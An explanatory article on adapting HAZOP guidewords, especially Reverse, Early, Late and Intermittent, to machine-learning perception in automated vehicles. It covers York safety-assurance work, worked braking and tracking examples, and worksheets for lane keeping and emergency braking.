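# Applying HAZOP guidewords to machine-learning perception in automated vehicles: Reverse, Early, Late and Intermittent

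## HAZOP guidewords and what a vehicle's perception system reports

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a method for finding how a design could become dangerous. A small team works through the design piece by piece and asks what would happen if each quantity differed from its intended value. The team forms these questions using short prompts called guidewords, such as No, More, Reverse and Late. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the mid-1960s for new process plants, and analysts have since applied it to railways, medical devices and software.

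In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) of the University of York adapted the HAZOP guidewords to perception in automated vehicles. A vehicle's perception system turns camera images and other sensor data into an account of the road ahead. Much of this work uses machine learning, meaning software that developers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. Four of the adapted guidewords, Reverse, Early, Late and Intermittent, concern direction and time. Applying them requires some knowledge of HAZOP and of what a perception system outputs from moment to moment.

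### How a study proceeds

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the standard for the method, IEC 61882. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British Standards Institution's printing of the first edition, calls for a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. A leader from outside the design team runs the sessions and a recorder takes notes. The designer explains how the system should work, and a representative of the users explains the conditions it will meet. The examination goes like this:

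1. Divide the system into parts small enough that the team can state what each one is for. That statement is the design intent.
2. Choose a parameter of the part, such as flow, temperature or the timing of a signal.
3. Apply a guideword to the parameter and state the deviation that results. Temperature with More gives "temperature too high".
4. Decide whether the deviation is credible. If it is, look backwards for its causes and forwards for its consequences.
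5. Note any protection that the design already has, and agree on actions, with a name against each.
6. Repeat for the other guidewords, then the other parameters, then the other parts.

BSI's introductory example is a small chemical plant. Pumps move materials A and B from separate tanks into a reactor, where they combine. A must always be in excess of B, or the reactor may explode. The team picks the pipe that carries A, whose design intent is to transfer A continuously and at a higher rate than B.

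Applying the guideword No to the parameter flow gives the deviation "no flow of A". The tank may be empty, the pump may have stopped, or the line may be blocked. B keeps arriving, so the consequence is an explosion. The drawing shows no safeguard, so the team asks for a flow meter on the line with an alarm and a trip that stops pump B. Applying Reverse to the same flow gives a deviation in which material runs from the reactor back into the tank and contaminates it. This can happen when the pressure in the reactor exceeds the pump's delivery pressure, and the team proposes a non-return valve. The guideword only prompts the team to look for causes, and an engineer has to identify reactor pressure as one.

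The classical list has eleven guidewords. The meanings below follow the definitions in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016), which applies HAZOP to robots that help patients stand and walk. The accompanying examples come from process plants.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No (or Not) | The design achieves no part of its intent | No flow |
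| More | A quantity is too large | Pressure too high |
| Less | A quantity is too small | Flow rate too low |
| As well as | The design achieves its intent, with something added | Impurities in the material |
| Part of | The design achieves only some of its intent | One ingredient of a mixture missing |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intent happens | Flow runs backwards |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | Transfer of the wrong material |
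| Early | An event comes too soon by the clock | Cooling starts ahead of its set time |
| Late | An event comes too late by the clock | Cooling starts behind its set time |
| Before | An event comes too soon in a sequence | Heating precedes mixing when it should follow |
| After | An event comes too late in a sequence | Heating follows mixing when it should precede |

The last four are easy to confuse. Early and Late describe when an event happens by the clock, whereas Before and After describe its order relative to other events. Suppose a batch should start cooling at two o'clock, once mixing has finished. If cooling starts at half past two, after mixing has finished, it is Late but in the correct order. If cooling starts at two o'clock but mixing has not begun, it is on time but out of order, so the guideword that applies is Before.

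Under the 2001 text, teams may add their own guidewords if they settle on them before the examination begins. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), keeps the tables of guidewords but titles them as examples. Teams may therefore use Intermittent, although it is not among the eleven. Choosing guidewords well is harder because, as Guiochet points out, no systematic procedure exists for adapting them to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does it. Each added guideword also increases the number of deviations to discuss. One task of Guiochet's walking robot, helping a patient to stand, has nine conditions, so six guidewords produce 54 possible deviations.

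### From pipework to software

To apply HAZOP to computer systems, analysts replace the diagram of pipes with a diagram of data flows, and the fluid with messages. Pumfrey (1999) traces this history in a York doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. From 1988 ICI checked all its new computerised controls with CHAZOP, which was a checklist drawn from past incidents rather than a guideword study. Proposals for true HAZOP studies of computer systems appeared from 1992, and the British Ministry of Defence later sponsored work that became Defence Standard 00-58.

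Some guidewords from process plants do not transfer well to software. In the 2001 standard, the table interpreting guidewords for programmable electronics lists Reverse as "Normally not relevant". Fluid can flow backwards through a pipe when the pressure is higher at the far end, but data does not reverse direction in this way. Reverse therefore needs a new meaning for software, such as the one Molloy and McDermid gave it when they applied it to the sign of a number.

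Pumfrey's own method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), dates from the same decade and starts somewhere else. It treats each communication in a program as a service, which delivers one piece of information with a certain value at a certain time. Five guidewords cover the ways in which that can go wrong:

- Omission: the communication never happens.
- Commission: a communication happens when none should.
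- Early: it comes too soon, either against a deadline or relative to other events.
- Late: it comes too late, in either of the same two senses.
- Value: it carries the wrong data.

Early and Late therefore remained in use for software, and in SHARD they also cover what Before and After had covered. SHARD's list of guidewords is short because of experience in trials. For a study of an avionics subsystem, Pumfrey had prepared a detailed table of guidewords fitted to the types of data and communication in the design, but the team kept stopping to argue about the table and revise it. Pumfrey concluded that guidewords matter most as "discussion starters". A later study applied six broad guidewords to a computer-assisted braking system. Two researchers spent about 300 hours on it and analysed 73 deviations in nine data flows.

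Molloy and McDermid considered SHARD for perception but returned to the original eleven HAZOP guidewords, because SHARD implicitly assumes simple flows, such as single numbers, and a camera image is far richer. They also preferred HAZOP's flow-based view to STPA, a newer method that treats safety as a control problem. Their argument about images is fair for a perception system's input but weaker for its output, which is a list of objects with a few numbers attached to each. Still, the list changes in length from frame to frame, entries can swap identity, and a single entry can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a team using a word like Value would have to work out for itself many of the specific ways the output could be wrong.

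### From a camera frame to the brakes

Molloy and McDermid divide an automated vehicle into four stages: Sense, Understand, Decide and Act. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) uses three: perception, planning and control. The order of events is the same in both.

A camera captures a frame, and the detector, usually a neural network, returns a list of objects. Each entry has a box that marks where the object is, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score, such as 93% for "pedestrian". Molloy and McDermid warn that the score looks like a probability but is usually not a statistically sound one, and that networks are often over-confident about things that were rare in their training data. Designers typically set a threshold, and the software discards any entry that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes more phantom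 objects but also discards more real ones.

A single frame gives positions but no history, so the tracker matches the new boxes to the objects it is already following and calculates each object's speed and direction from its change in position. Many trackers confirm a new object only after a few consecutive matches, since one stray box may be noise, and keep an object for a few frames after its detections stop. Both practices smooth out flicker, but the first also delays confirmation. At ten frames a second, a wait of three frames is a delay of three tenths of a second.

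The world model, the vehicle's internal picture of its surroundings, contains the tracked objects, lane markings, traffic signals and the vehicle's own speed. Most vehicles also use radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and merge the results. The decision stage predicts where each object will go next and chooses a path and a speed for the vehicle. If an object's predicted path crosses the vehicle's, the decision stage commands the brakes.

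The decision stage has no other view of the road to check the world model against, so it must treat the model as ground truth, meaning what is really there. Molloy and McDermid conclude that a correct decision algorithm can still behave unsafely if the model is misleading enough. They add that no model is ever exact, because sensors have limited resolution and because signals and software take time, so the model always lags slightly behind the road. The guideword "Late" must therefore mean a delay long enough to matter.

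Errors in the list of objects come in a few basic kinds. A false negative is a real object that the detector does not report. The world model then shows free road where there is an obstacle, and the car may drive into it. A false positive is a reported object that is not there. The usual danger is that automatic emergency braking stops the car unnecessarily and the driver behind runs into it. In a misclassification, the object is real and the box is in the right place, but the class is wrong. The decision stage can use the class to predict movement, so a person classified as a parked vehicle has a very different predicted path from a person classified as a pedestrian.

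### Deviation, cause, hazard and harm

BSI defines a deviation as a departure from the design intent, harm as injury or damage, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For vehicles, it helps to use "hazard" only for situations of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a person in the road, and "deviation" for faults inside the perception system.

A car travels at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, along a street of parked vans. A pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, is 1.8 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared stops the car in about 14 metres, so if it brakes at once, it stops 11 metres short of the pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian for one second, the car covers 14 metres before it brakes. It then has only 11 metres left and is still moving at about 22 km/h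 when it reaches the pedestrian.

The deviation is the pedestrian's absence from the list of objects for one second. Its cause might be a training set with few examples of people half hidden by vans. The hazard is the car holding its speed towards a person in its path, and the harm is the injury. Each can occur without the next. If the pedestrian jumps back in time, there is a hazard but no harm. If the pedestrian is 60 metres away and everything else is the same, the detector still misses them for that second, but the car stops more than 30 metres short, so the same deviation creates no hazard. A different design could also have saved the pedestrian at 25 metres, if a radar had reported an obstacle while the camera's detector did not.

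For this reason Molloy and McDermid hold that nobody can judge a deviation without knowing the system's design and its operational context, meaning the driving situation at the time. HAZOP practice fits that view. Older studies often recorded only the hazardous deviations, but Pumfrey reports that most had moved to recording every deviation the team discussed, with a justification for each one it accepted. The team cannot rely on a general rule for converting perception errors into vehicle-level risk. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of methods for catching such errors while the vehicle is running, calls it an unsolved problem to establish how they affect the safety of the entire system.

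### Design intent for a learned detector

To identify a deviation, engineers need a statement of the intended behaviour. For the chemical plant, one line was enough, and for conventional software they can usually consult a written specification. A learned detector has no specification that covers every input. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) illustrates the difficulty by asking what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. A rule about legs, height or upright posture will fail on somebody in a wheelchair or behind an umbrella. Developers therefore collect images, label the pedestrians in them, and train the network until its outputs match the labels. This approach is hard to reconcile with ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements and can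 check each refinement against them.

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes training data as an implicit specification for a component that engineers want to detect all the elements that affect control decisions and no others. It acknowledges that neither this aim nor the data is mathematically precise. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* argues that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs while a training set covers only its own examples. This stricter view is more useful to a HAZOP team, which is concerned with pedestrians unlike any in the training set.

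The solution is to state the intent relative to ground truth. Analysts then specify what a correct output would be, given where the pedestrian actually is, without having to specify how to recognise a pedestrian. *The missing link* (2021) cites an example in which analysts start with the requirement that the vehicle shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive from it a requirement that the detector shall report the position of pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their actual position. *The missing link* also criticises an existing template for arguing the safety of learned components because it doesn't detail how to derive the second kind of requirement from the first. Molloy and McDermid's method is meant to fill the same gap. When their analysis identifies a cause of a hazard, the team writes a derived safety requirement to prevent it or reduce its effects.

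In a HAZOP meeting, the team stipulates the ground truth, for example that a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. In testing, people establish it by labelling recorded frames. On the road, the vehicle has no ground truth to compare with its world model.

The 50-centimetre rule describes a single instant, but guidewords about time need an intent that covers a period of time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives one such intent, in which the system assigns a class to each new object within one second of detecting it, and the class then stays the same until the object disappears. A class assigned after 1.4 seconds is Late, and one that flips between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" is Intermittent. If the rule is too strict, engineers can instead require the right class in at least four frames out of five. But the one-second limit starts at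 detection, so a detector that first reports a pedestrian three seconds after she steps into view can still satisfy the rule. To catch that failure, engineers have to start the time limit when she becomes visible.

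## The York guideword set: how Reverse, Early, Late and Intermittent were redefined

A rule such as "report the pedestrian within one second of her becoming visible" has to come from an analysis of what the car needs. Molloy and McDermid published their method for finding such rules in August 2022. A journal version, with Sepeedeh Shahbeigi as third author, followed in the magazine *Computer* in November 2024. In the 2022 version, Molloy and McDermid dropped two of the eleven classical guidewords, added one, and defined each of the resulting ten for machine perception.

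### The gap in existing guidance

York researchers have written two linked sets of guidance on the safety of autonomous systems. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole vehicle, while Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers a single learned component, such as a detector.

Engineers who follow both SACE and AMLAS still need another way to identify a learned component's safety requirements. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) stops at the requirements for subsystems and refers readers to AMLAS for learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS as starting after safety requirements have been allocated to the component, and its template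 for the safety argument explicitly lists this assumption. Molloy and McDermid knew of no analysis method that would identify those requirements, so they offered their own.

A worked example from Paterson and colleagues illustrates how much analysis the assumption takes for granted. A car has to obey stop signs. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and consider how many signs the car will meet in that distance. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so they use the frame rate and the decision software's rules to work out how many frames must contain a detection. Top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away detection must begin. As a result, the detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Two further requirements keep phantom signs below 1% of frames and position errors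 within 1.2 metres. Most of the vehicle-level analysis needed to justify such numbers is outside the scope of the AMLAS paper.

A percentage of frames also doesn't show when the misses occur. Suppose testers pool an equal number of frames from each of twenty stop signs. A detector that finds nineteen signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth scores 95%. A detector that misses every sign for only the first four metres of an 80-metre approach, driven at a steady speed, also scores 95%. A car with the first detector drives through a stop sign, while a car with the second almost certainly stops. A team that applied No and Late to "detection of a stop sign" would discuss these failures separately and could write a requirement for each.

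In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe the York method as a bridge between SACE and AMLAS. They call it Safety Assurance of Understanding in Autonomous Systems (SAUS) and use it to look for errors in the world model. A companion method looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect.

A year later, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that SACE and AMLAS still did not explain in detail how to define or assess safety requirements for a learned component. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a York guidance page for the car industry, Hawkins also reports little guidance on how to interpret the HAZOP guidewords for automated driving or bring driving scenarios into the analysis.

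### Ten guidewords for perception

Each York interpretation compares what the system reports with what is in the scene, or with what the vehicle needs to behave safely.

| Guideword | York interpretation |
|---|---|
| No (or Not) | The system fails to identify a relevant element of the scene (false negative) |
| More | It identifies more elements than are relevant (multiple false positives) |
| Less | It identifies fewer elements than are relevant (multiple false negatives) |
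| As well as | It identifies an element that is not there (false positive) |
| Part of | It fails to identify an element that is there (false negative) |
| Other than | It gives an element the wrong class, such as "static object" for a pedestrian |
| Reverse | A scalar or vector value has the wrong sign, so that a pedestrian appears to move towards the vehicle rather than away |
| Early | It identifies an object earlier than safe behaviour requires, perhaps triggering an unnecessary response |
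| Late | It identifies an object later than safe behaviour requires |
| Intermittent | An element is present in some images but not in others, or its class changes from image to image |

Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that No, More, Less, As well as and Part of overlap, and suggest that with experience analysts might reduce them to "false positive" and "false negative". More and Less might still be useful for errors in counting, such as when the system reports five pedestrians in a group of three. Molloy and McDermid use the same photograph of a crossing to illustrate both No and Part of. In it, the detector has missed one pedestrian who is partly behind another and two who are partly behind trees.

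Overlapping guidewords take up the team's time, so Molloy and McDermid recommend noting when a word gives the same result as an earlier one and moving on. They had little evidence about how a shorter or longer list would perform. When they wrote the paper, they were applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building to get initial feedback, so they based their choice of ten words mostly on judgement and on reported failures of perception systems.

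The York guideword set drops Before and After because the analysis concerns what the world model contains, not the order in which the system identified it. The paper mentions one possible exception, in radar and lidar, but sets it aside "for now". These sensors send out a signal and time its return, and a signal that bounces off a second surface takes a longer route, so returns can arrive out of order.

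Order can matter in other parts of the software too. If a program processes two frames in the wrong order and ignores their time stamps, the tracker calculates a pedestrian's movement backwards, so someone walking away appears to be approaching. A team using the York list could record this deviation under Reverse, but the list no longer has a guideword about sequence, so the team would have to think of swapped frames without a prompt.

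Molloy and McDermid added Intermittent because of experience with real malfunctions, in which a system identifies an object, misses it and then identifies it again. They accept that this could be a special case of No, since every gap is a false negative, but they keep a separate word because it explicitly encourages the team to consider such cases. This is a good reason if guidewords work mainly as discussion starters, as Pumfrey found. The word also had a precedent in automated driving, as Hawkins lists it among seven guidewords from a 2018 US government study of lane centring.

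### What the four words cover

**Reverse** applies to a quantity whose sign carries meaning. For example, a car may be closing on the vehicle ahead at 3 metres a second while its perception system reports that the gap is opening at the same speed. Strictly, changing the sign of a vector such as velocity reverses every component, so a person walking away and to the left appears to be walking closer and to the right. The York definition does not specify whether an error in only one component counts. Including it makes sense because a pedestrian whose sideways movement alone has the wrong sign can appear to be leaving the car's path while stepping into it.

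With a camera, this deviation usually arises in the tracker, because the tracker calculates velocity. At ten frames a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres between frames. If one position estimate is 10 centimetres too far forward and the next is 10 centimetres too far back, the person appears to have moved 6 centimetres in the wrong direction. Measuring over a whole second makes the error much less likely, because the person has then moved 1.4 metres. But collecting the data takes that whole second, so reducing the risk of Reverse this way increases the risk of Late.

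Molloy and McDermid redefine **Late** relative to what safe behaviour requires instead of clock time, because a pedestrian has no set time for appearing on a road. A detection that comes 0.4 seconds after a pedestrian becomes visible is Late only if the delay leaves the car unable to respond safely.

**Early** is harder to interpret. The phrase "earlier than necessary for safe behaviour" literally describes most good detections. If a car needs to start braking 14 metres from a pedestrian, detecting her at 60 metres does no harm. The danger comes from the unnecessary response that the definition also mentions, in which the car brakes for a person who is still far away or about to stop at the kerb. Whether it does so depends on the decision stage as well as on perception, so a team applying Early to a detector has to find out what the decision software does with distant objects. If the software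 only tracks them, early detection is an advantage.

**Intermittent** covers two faults. An object can drop out of the list of detections and return, or it can stay in the list while its class keeps changing. A gap can make the road look clear, whereas a change of class leaves the obstacle in the list but may alter its predicted path. Gaps overlap with the guideword *No*, and class changes overlap with *Other than*. Teams may find it easier to give each fault its own row in the worksheet, since a requirement that limits gaps does not keep the class stable.

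### Why a photograph cannot show a timing error

Molloy and McDermid illustrate several guidewords with single images, but they note that illustrating Early and Late would need image sequences or video. They use the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as a real example of both Late and Intermittent.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A camera takes ten frames, 0.1 seconds apart, and a pedestrian is in full view in all of them. In the table, 1 means the detector reports her and 0 means it misses her.

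| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermittent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector misses the pedestrian in frame 3 of every sequence, so nobody could tell from that frame alone which deviation had occurred. Frame 7 doesn't distinguish Late from Intermittent either, because it shows a correct detection in both sequences.

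A test that reports only the share of frames with a detection does not distinguish Late from Intermittent. Each has six detections and four misses, so both score 60%.

Some deviations do not appear in such a table. If the detector reports the pedestrian in all ten frames, the row reads 1111111111, even if the tracker has the sign of her velocity wrong, her class alternates between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", or the car brakes for her long before it needs to. Analysts have to record velocity to find Reverse, and class to find a changing class. To find Early, they need to know how the vehicle responded and whether the response was necessary.

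Even with a complete video, analysts need two reference times to identify Late: when the pedestrian could first be seen and when the car needed to respond. They must calculate the second and judge the first, since a person emerging from behind a van may show an arm several frames before the rest of her body.

The car in the earlier street example travels at 50 km/h and can stop in about 14 metres. If the pedestrian first becomes visible at 25 metres, the car must start braking within 0.8 seconds. In the sequence labelled Late, the first detection comes at 0.4 seconds. If the software and brakes add no delay, the car stops in time, so the detection is not Late under the York definition.

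If she first becomes visible at 18 metres, the car must start braking within 0.3 seconds. The same detection at 0.4 seconds is now Late, and the car hits her at about 16 km/h. Rain can also make the detection Late. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration from 7 to 4 metres per second squared and she first becomes visible at 25 metres, the car has to brake almost immediately. Detection at 0.4 seconds then leads to a collision at about 22 km/h. The detector's output is identical in all three cases.

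Engineers can do this calculation in advance and use the result to set a limit for the detector. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres a second. When the detector loses the lane markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for no more than 0.94 seconds, during which the car travels about 29 metres. The detector must therefore go fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which implies a rate of 100 frames a second.

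A limit on consecutive misses can distinguish sequences that a percentage cannot. In the ten-frame example, the longest run of misses is four frames for Late, two for Intermittent and ten for No. With a limit of three, Intermittent passes and the other two fail. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify such limits by arguing that a driving system may tolerate isolated errors but not sustained ones. Their approach suits lane markings, which a tracker can briefly extrapolate. It may be less suitable for a newly visible pedestrian, because the tracker has no earlier detections to extrapolate from.

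### Hazardous internal system states

Molloy and McDermid introduce the term hazardous internal system state, or HISS, for a situation in which the vehicle's model of its environment, or of its own state, differs significantly from ground truth. The vehicle's own state matters because a car can also make an unsafe decision if its model wrongly shows that its brakes are working. A HISS arises where the Understand stage passes the world model to the Decide stage, and it can cause a hazard.

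The definition depends heavily on the word "significantly". Molloy and McDermid include it because no world model is exact, but the size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. A phantom truck in a field beside the road is a large error that may have no effect, while a one-metre error can place a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the lane. The error therefore has to be significant for safety in the situation at hand. Molloy and McDermid likewise conclude that analysts need to know the system's design and operational context to decide whether a deviation is a HISS.

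They illustrate this with two images from Tesla cars. In one, the car's display shows a truck crossing ahead where there is only cloud. They classify this under the guideword "As well as" and compare it to pareidolia, the tendency to see patterns that are not there, such as faces in clouds. They consider it unlikely to be hazardous because the phantom truck will disappear as the car moves on.

In the other image, the car has classified the moon as an amber traffic light. The paper treats this as a wrong classification, which belongs under Other than. The car might start to slow down, depending on the road and how near the light appears to be. Drivers behind would not expect it to slow for a light that does not exist, and one might run into it.

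A team could reasonably swap the guidewords in these two cases, because the cloud is a real object given the wrong class and the moon leads the system to report a traffic light that is not there. The choice matters little as long as the team discusses both errors.

The judgements about danger matter more, and they depend on facts that are not in the images. The cloud is harmless only if the false truck disappears before the car brakes hard for it. With a lorry close behind on a motorway, even brief braking could cause a collision. The moon stays in almost the same position in the sky as the car drives, so the false light might last much longer than the false truck. But a car that checks traffic lights against a map could reject the moon at once where there is no junction.

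The danger of missing an object also depends on context. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may pose negligible risk, whereas missing one in the vehicle's path could be catastrophic. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. For this reason, Molloy and McDermid apply their guidewords to written scenarios that specify details such as the type of road, the weather and what the vehicle is meant to do.

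Running the Late and Intermittent sequences through two different trackers shows the effect of the vehicle's design. The pedestrian again becomes visible at 25 metres on a dry road, so the car must start braking within 0.8 seconds. One tracker confirms an object after two consecutive detections and keeps it through up to two missed frames. It confirms the pedestrian at 0.5 seconds in the Late sequence. In the Intermittent sequence, it confirms her at 0.1 seconds and never loses her, because no gap is longer than two frames. The car can stop in both cases, but it has more time in the Intermittent sequence.

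The other tracker requires three consecutive detections to reduce false positives. In the Late sequence, it confirms the pedestrian at 0.6 seconds, in time for the car to stop. In the Intermittent sequence, the detector never reports her in more than two frames in a row, so the tracker never confirms her and the car passes the last point at which it could have stopped. A team that ranked Intermittent as the milder deviation because of its shorter gaps would therefore be right only for the first design.

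## The York worksheets for lane keeping and emergency braking

Molloy and McDermid demonstrate their method on an automated lane keeping system, which steers a car within its lane and controls its speed. They divide the system into services and fill in worksheets for four of them. Lane centring uses a camera to steer the car along the middle of its lane. The other three use radar. Adaptive cruise control follows the vehicle ahead, automatic emergency braking stops for it, and forward collision warning alerts the driver. Molloy and McDermid also promise a worksheet for lane departure warning, but the paper does not contain one.

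The worksheets illustrate the method but do not test it. They cover a generic car, and the paper reports no team sessions, no tests of a real detector and no comparison with another form of analysis. Two years later, McDermid and colleagues acknowledged that the wider York approach still had "limitations and issues of maturity". They described applications of AMLAS, including wildfire detection by satellite and emergency braking for pedestrians, but none of the perception HAZOP.

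### The scenario form and the columns

Each analysis starts with a form that describes the driving scenario. The form for lane centring reads roughly as follows.

| Field | Entry for lane centring |
|---|---|
| Primary environment | Motorways, A roads and urban roads |
| Goal | Detect the driving lane and keep the car in its centre |
| Scope | Blank |
| Pre-conditions | The car is on a road with recognised lane markings |
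| Success | Speed and steering keep the car safely in the centre of the lane |
| Failure | The car leaves its lane or the carriageway |
| Actors | The car's control system |
| Trigger | The car is travelling along a marked road |
| Description | Detect the marked road, then send speed and steering commands to the vehicle controls |

An extra line covers the case where the system cannot find a marked road and reports the failure to the driver. The "Failure" entry comes from an earlier hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, so the team already knows the hazard and is looking for its causes.

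The "Scope" field, which is for restrictions such as the weather in which the system must work, is blank on all four forms. Yet many worksheet rows give "environmental factors" as a cause. Without a stated scope, a team cannot tell whether lane markings hidden by heavy rain are a design fault or a condition in which the driver should not have been using the system.

The worksheet itself has nine columns. This is the row for a lane curvature with the wrong sign:

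| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic lane centring |
| Parameter | Current lane curvature |
| Guideword | Reverse |
| Deviation | The system reports the reverse of the actual curvature |
| Hazard | The car steers the wrong way through the curve |
| Situation | Motorway, A road or urban road |
| Consequence | On a motorway, the car may leave its lane and confuse or frustrate other drivers. On an A road or urban road, it may cross traffic lanes and collide, causing damage, injury or death |
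| Causes | Faulty camera, wrong interpretation of camera data, or a data value out of range |
| Derived safety requirements | Omitted from the published tables |

The "Situation" column lets analysts record several consequences for one deviation. For example, if cruise control overestimates how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead, it leaves a larger gap than it needs. On a motorway, another vehicle may cut into the gap, while on an A road, traffic builds up behind and frustrated drivers overtake. Both outcomes can contribute to a collision.

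Molloy and McDermid describe a few derived requirements in the text instead of the tables. For the overestimated closing speed, the measurement would have to stay within a stated error. For a collision warning that never comes, the sensors would have to diagnose their own failures, or the software would have to check one sensor against another.

The "Causes" column is the least informative for a machine-learned detector. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears throughout the lane-centring rows and could mean almost any mistake by a neural network. Elsewhere in the paper, Molloy and McDermid distinguish objects the system misses, objects it detects but rejects because it cannot classify them, objects it misclassifies, and illusions. Those categories would be more useful in the column because they call for different remedies. A team might add training images for missed objects but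 change the software's rules for rejected ones.

Across the four services, the worksheets cover 20 parameters and 94 deviations, each in three situations. Reverse accounts for 14 of the deviations, Intermittent for 20, and Early and Late for two each.

### Wrong signs in curvature, speed and distance

The row for reversed lane curvature lists collision as a consequence on A roads and urban roads but not on motorways. This is probably because many A roads have no barrier between opposing lanes, so a car that leaves its lane may meet oncoming vehicles. Omitting collision from the motorway entry is still hard to defend.

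Shahbeigi and colleagues give suitable figures for a test in their lane-centring study. Their car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres a second in a lane 3.7 metres wide, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. A car's sideways acceleration in a curve is its speed squared divided by the curve's radius. For a 1,000-metre radius, that is just under 1 metre per second squared. If the car steers equally hard in the wrong direction, it accelerates away from the centre of the lane at twice that rate. It reaches the edge of its lane after about one second and has moved a full lane's width after about two.

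If a lorry is in the next lane, the result is a collision, not just confusion. A limit on sideways acceleration would not prevent it, since the United Nations regulation that Molloy and McDermid cite allows 3 metres per second squared in normal operation. The calculation assumes that the car steers by the reported curvature alone. A controller that also measures the car's distance from the lane centre would detect the drift and correct it, so the team needs to know how the controller works before filling in the row.

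In the cruise-control worksheet, applying Reverse to relative velocity makes the car close the gap when it should widen it, and vice versa. The worksheet lists erratic driving and a possible collision as the consequence on all three types of road. For emergency braking, the listed consequence is that the brake command may never come.

Suppose the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away and the gap is closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision is four seconds. If the radar reports that the gap is opening at 10 metres a second, the software calculates that there will be no collision. The reported speed is plausible, so the software cannot reject it from that reading alone, but it can compare the speed with successive distance readings. If the distance falls by one metre every tenth of a second, the gap cannot be opening.

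A distance with the wrong sign is easier to catch. If a forward-facing sensor gave the distance to the vehicle ahead as minus 40 metres, that would place the vehicle behind the car, outside the sensor's field of view. Molloy and McDermid mark such values as physically impossible in their worksheets and call for a requirement to detect and reject them. They concede that this may seem obvious, but cite a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

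Rejecting the value leaves the car without a measured distance to the vehicle ahead. This changes the deviation from Reverse to No, or to Intermittent if good readings soon return. Molloy and McDermid suggest flagging an error in the status of the sensor or software, but a complete requirement would also specify how the braking system responds to that flag.

### Intermittent lane markings and speeds

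All 20 parameters have a row for Intermittent. When the camera recognises lane markings only intermittently, so does the car's lane following become intermittent. The listed consequences are erratic driving and a possible collision, and they are the same for all three types of road. When cruise control receives the relative velocity intermittently, the car's following distance varies, with the same consequences.

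The emergency-braking worksheet lists a milder result for the same fault. Its row for intermittent relative velocity lists intermittent brake commands and "driver frustration". But a later row, for a brake command that never comes, lists intermittent relative velocity among the causes and a collision as the consequence. The later row is the better guide, because if the relative velocity is missing during the second in which the car has to brake, the car may hit the vehicle ahead.

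None of these rows specifies how long a gap lasts. At 31 metres a second, a car travels about 30 centimetres during a gap of a hundredth of a second and 93 metres during a gap of three seconds, yet both have the same entry in the table. A requirement derived from these rows would have to distinguish short gaps from long ones.

Shahbeigi and colleagues show what such a requirement could look like. They start with a rule for the whole vehicle, which must stay within a safe area of the road with less than a one in 100 million chance of failure per hour. From this they derive a rule for perception. The error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, or about 1.4 seconds at 100 frames a second. Their format for the learned component's requirements includes:

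- the driving conditions in which the rule applies
- a quantity to measure and a limit on it
- the number of frames over which to measure it
- an acceptable probability of failure
- the level of confidence required.

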